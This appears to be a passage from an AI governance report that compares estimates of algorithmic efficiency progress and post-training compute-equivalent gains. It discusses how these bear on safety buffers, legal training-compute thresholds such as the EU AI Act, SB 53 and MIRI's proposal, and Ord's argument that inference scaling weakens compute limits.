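Estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability differ widely, partly because some include post-training. In a 2024 paper that Epoch AI published, Ho and colleagues measured ability by how well models predict text and left post-training out. They estimated that the compute needed halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall per year. They also estimated that more compute and data accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance, and new algorithms for the rest.

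*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead, so it captures at least some post-training gains. After placing each model on a single capability scale, the researchers assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b,$$

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since models within a family differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which corresponds to a fall in required compute of

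$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

times a year. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9.

The slope k is in the exponent, like the baseline's slope in the CEG formula, so small errors in k have large effects. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1 to 50.

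The method also assumes that every improvement, including reasoning training, shifts b and leaves k unchanged, which is another form of the common-scale assumption. The paper gives GPT-4o a capability score of 1.77 and o1 at its high setting a score of 2.28. Under this assumption, if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with little extra compute, the difference is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 21, or by anywhere from 13 to 70 depending on which Llama family is used to set k. Epoch AI's direct estimates for reasoning models centred on 10.

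Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got much higher rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used models released from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate across the levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by how reliable he judged each level to be was about 60-fold. Taking other studies into account, he estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

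The table compares the three estimates. The last column shows how long the compute needed for a given ability would take to fall tenfold.

| Estimate | Measure of ability | Post-training gains | Fall in compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Predicting text | Left out | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks | Included | 6 times | 15 months |
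| MIRI | Index of 10 benchmarks | Included | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

### How much of the difference comes from post-training

A rough calculation suggests that post-training could explain the gap between the first two estimates but not the third. If reasoning training brought a single tenfold gain during the two and a half years of Scher's data, that gain would average a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying this by the 2.8 for pretraining gives 7, close to the 6 in the second row. Reaching Scher's figures would take another factor of 2 to 9 a year.

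His data also suggest other causes. Two of his score levels start only in January 2025, when reasoning models already existed, yet the compute needed to reach them still fell by factors of 16 and 26 a year. He compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and did better once it could reason before answering. But the two base models performed about equally well, so most of the saving in compute came before the reasoning training.

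One likely cause is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. Scher included distilled models because developers will still have stronger models to learn from in the future, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded the ones it could identify. His rate therefore describes how quickly others can reproduce an ability that a leading model already has. A forecaster who used it to estimate how quickly better methods improve the best models would probably overestimate progress.

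Scher's method can also exaggerate the rate. It follows the models with the lowest compute, so a single compute estimate that is far too low can set the trend. The index includes tasks such as using tools as an agent, which few developers trained for in 2023, so older models look worse on it than they did on the tests of their time. The rates at different levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, although nobody had found a tenfold improvement in that week. When Scher removed models one at a time to check whether any single model was driving his results, most of the rates stayed high.

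Each model's score comes from its highest reasoning setting, but the compute figures leave out inference. Part of the apparent saving in training compute therefore comes from using more compute per answer. Scher considers this a minor problem because a single task usually costs little compared with the budgets of many bad actors. He cites a paper in which language models developed cybersecurity exploits for about $24 per successful exploit. For a widely used product, however, the extra inference compute can soon exceed the saving, as the break-even calculation for smaller models showed.

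A critic who thought the method unreliable still agreed that 3 was too low. Scher predicted that by late September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from a year earlier, with a twentieth of its training compute, while the critic predicted about a thirteenth. They disagreed less about the rate than about how much to trust the calculation.

### Whether post-training gains are efficiency gains

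Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, that such rates combine changes that should be counted separately. Apart from the transformer and the correction of model proportions in 2022, he thinks better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of 10 in training compute since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He puts better data in a separate category, and reasoning training, tools and training on human preferences in another, for changes that matter but can't really be measured as efficiency.

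He also considers the eight-month halving time mostly an artefact, citing Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Suppose the transformer needed N times less compute than the older design in 2018 and 10N times less at 2025 scale. A developer who switched in 2018 and then only built larger models would appear to have made another tenfold algorithmic gain, about 39 percent a year, without changing any algorithm. That part of the gain would stop if training runs stopped growing, so a forecaster who projects slower growth in compute must also project slower algorithmic progress.

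Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He splits this measured 600-fold saving, mostly by guesswork, into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

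Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he has already revised his figures. After readers objected that he had left out several improvements, he raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5 times to about 10 times. He had also questioned a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress runs at about fourfold a year, since this would mean a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Other readers defended the claim, suggesting that the rate had been lower in the past. Byrnes accepts that this may be true to a small extent, but still thinks Amodei counts some hardware gains twice. For example, if Anthropic bought more chips and some stood idle until engineers fixed the problem, the fix would count as algorithmic progress and the chips as growth in compute.

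An efficiency rate can reasonably leave out reasoning training if it is meant to measure how fast learning algorithms improve, but a forecast of what AI models will be able to do has to include it, either as a separate term or as a multiple of training compute. Which form is better depends on the tasks in the forecast, because reasoning training helps far more on some tasks than on others.

### Safety buffers

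Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release shows only what it can do with the enhancements available at the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended testing with the best available enhancements and treating the result as a lower bound. They also proposed a safety buffer, in which the developer takes protective measures, such as restricting access, at a level of ability below the one it considers dangerous. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time and considered a model to have reached a danger level if it passed half the tasks.

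Davidson and colleagues stated the buffer as a level of ability, and it is hard to convert a compute multiple into one. Suppose a developer would restrict a model that scored 60 percent on a test of a dangerous skill, and unenhanced models gain 15 points on that test per OOM of training compute. To leave room for a CEG of 10, the developer would have to act when an unenhanced model scored 45 percent, and for a CEG of 30, when it scored 38 percent. But both the 15-point gain and the CEG must be measured on a test of that skill, and most published CEGs were measured on mathematics, science questions and programming.

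A developer that keeps control of its model can manage with a smaller buffer, because it can watch how customers use the model and block risky enhancements. It cannot do this after publishing the model's parameters.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, used both compute multiples and time to decide when to retest a model. Anthropic promised a full round of tests when the model's effective compute in risky areas had risen fourfold since the last round, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. If post-training gains are threefold per year, six months of them amount to a factor of only 1.7, so the time limit would usually prompt new tests well before post-training alone reached the fourfold mark. The time limit also doesn't require anyone to estimate a CEG.

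### Limits on training compute

Several laws use training compute to pick out the models that need the most oversight, because compute is easy to count before a model is tested and more of it usually makes a model more capable. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP together with a company's revenue. A US executive order, since rescinded, also used 10^26 FLOP but had no revenue test.

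MIRI has proposed much lower limits as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for them. It would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would still allow many enhancements. The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically took under 1 percent of pretraining compute, which is less than 10^22 FLOP for a model at the 10^24 training limit. Reasoning training at the 3.75 percent DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, also within the limit. The rule would restrict further training of existing large models more, since 10^23 FLOP is only 1 percent of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP model.

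European rules have a similar gap. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An enhancement that uses little compute but has a CEG of 30 falls far below this threshold, which is based on the compute used for the modification and not on the improvement in capability.

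Fixed limits also weaken as pretraining methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each year algorithms become about 3 times as efficient and hardware gives about 1.3 times as much compute per dollar. To detect training up to a given level of ability, inspectors therefore have to monitor more and more compute or start with a wide margin. MIRI's proposal has a 100-fold margin between declared and banned runs. If developers kept improving their methods at the old pace, that margin would last about four and a half years at 2.8-fold a year and just over one year at 60-fold.

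### Ord's argument about inference

Toby Ord described a different weakness in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A model's developer or users can raise its performance by spending more compute on each answer, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. He proposed a rule of thumb:

$$\text{effective OOM} = \text{OOM of pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{OOM of inference}.$$

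A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27, since four orders of magnitude more inference compute, at 0.7 each, equal 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute. It would fall below all three legal limits while performing about as well as a model above them. Ord wrote that this threatened to break the whole approach.

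The amount of compute per answer isn't prohibitive for someone with few questions. By the square-root rule used earlier, the smaller model takes about 10^12 FLOP per token. With 10,000 times as much, the equivalent of a thousand-token answer takes 10^19 FLOP, and a hundred such answers take 10^21, a thousandth of the original training run. The total would reach the 10^27 FLOP needed to train the larger model only after about 100 million answers. Large-scale use would therefore take a lot of compute, but someone who wanted help with one weapon would need only a few good answers.

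Ord's rule matches the evidence on the exchange rate well. Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 OOM of inference per OOM of training is the same rate inverted, since 1/1.4 is about 0.7. He objects to the range over which Ord applies it, because scores in his data levelled off as models used more tokens. Villalobos and Atkinson also expected most trades to cover only 1 or 2 OOM of inference, or more where answers are easy to check, whereas Ord's example needs the rate to hold over 4 OOM.

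Eight months later, Ord (2025) took a milder position in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research centre GovAI. He wrote that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean abandoning them. Models trained with more compute also benefit from longer thinking, so the most capable ones will probably still be above the limits. The earlier essay had already mentioned plateaus, but stressed how quickly developers were getting past them. For instance, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

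He suggested a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models post-trained for long reasoning, alongside 10^26 for all others. He acknowledged that this would make the rules more complex. The lower threshold would also be easy to get around if a developer released a base model without such training, because another company could add the training for a few percent of the compute.

The alternative is to judge models by what they can do when given plenty of inference compute. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already asks developers to take inference compute into account. Unlike California's law, the AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, whatever its training compute.

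Developers can also use inference compute during training. In a process called iterated distillation and amplification, a model reasons at length about many problems, a new model learns to give the same answers directly, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with tree search. Without tree search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional player. If the method worked as well for language models, which Ord considers uncertain, a model could keep much of the gain from long reasoning without the extra compute for each answer.

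The EU counts inference during training towards its compute limit, so such a model could cross it. But the resulting duties apply only once the developer offers the model in the EU. A company could use a much stronger model internally without outsiders knowing, and a lower limit wouldn't solve this lack of disclosure.

### Lowering a limit to allow for later gains

If lawmakers set a limit of 10^25 FLOP and expect post-training to improve a model as much as 10 times the training compute would, they can divide the limit by 10, lowering it to 10^24. The typical range of 5 to 30 that Davidson and colleagues found gives a limit between 2 × 10^24 and about 3 × 10^23. The lower figure is roughly the training compute of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

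Dividing the limit by 10 makes sense only if 10^25 FLOP referred to models without the enhancement. If lawmakers chose that number after seeing what 10^25 FLOP models could do with tools and reasoning training, the limit already accounts for those gains, and dividing by 10 counts them twice. They should then lower the limit only for improvements they expect beyond the enhancements they had seen. They would also count gains twice if they divided by 10 and then reduced the limit every year at a rate that includes post-training, such as the sixfold rate.

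The factor of 10 also has to apply to the dangerous ability and to models trained with about 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the enhancement helps larger models more, as in the earlier example, where an enhanced model needed 4.6 times less compute to match an unenhanced model at 10^25 FLOP. The limit should then be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the same enhancement gives a 10^25 FLOP model a CEG of 10. Davidson and colleagues published a CEG of 1,700 for Minerva's fine-tuning on the MATH benchmark. For a skill with a CEG that large, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would be about 170 times too high. With the earlier S-curve estimate of 200, it would be 20 times too high.

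If the gain comes from using far more compute per answer, the lower limit is a sensible precaution against someone who needs answers to only a few important questions, but it is harder to justify as a protection against harms that require millions of answers.

For some abilities, such as carrying out a chemical synthesis with laboratory equipment, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is undefined, so a compute limit cannot be divided by it. A rule about such an ability has to apply to the equipment or to the combined system of model and equipment.
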